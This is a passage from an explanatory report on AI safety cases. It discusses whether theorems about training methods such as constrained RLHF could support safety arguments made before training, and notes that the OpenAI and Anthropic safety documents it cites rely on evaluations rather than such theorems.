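A developer may also want a safety case before training begins. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. With no finished model to test, the developer could point to earlier models trained in a similar way, but the example of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how unreliable such evidence can be. A theorem about the training method could help if the developer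 could show that the training run would meet the theorem's assumptions.

The companies do not make this argument in their main statements of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra supports its claims with tests, simulations and monitoring, and mentions no theorem about constrained RLHF or any other training method. The findings on harmlessness and alignment in Anthropic's executive summary for Opus 5.5 also come from evaluations. These documents do not show whether either company uses constrained RLHF. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pre-training data to its grading during reinforcement learning, and this description fits constrained and unconstrained methods equally well.
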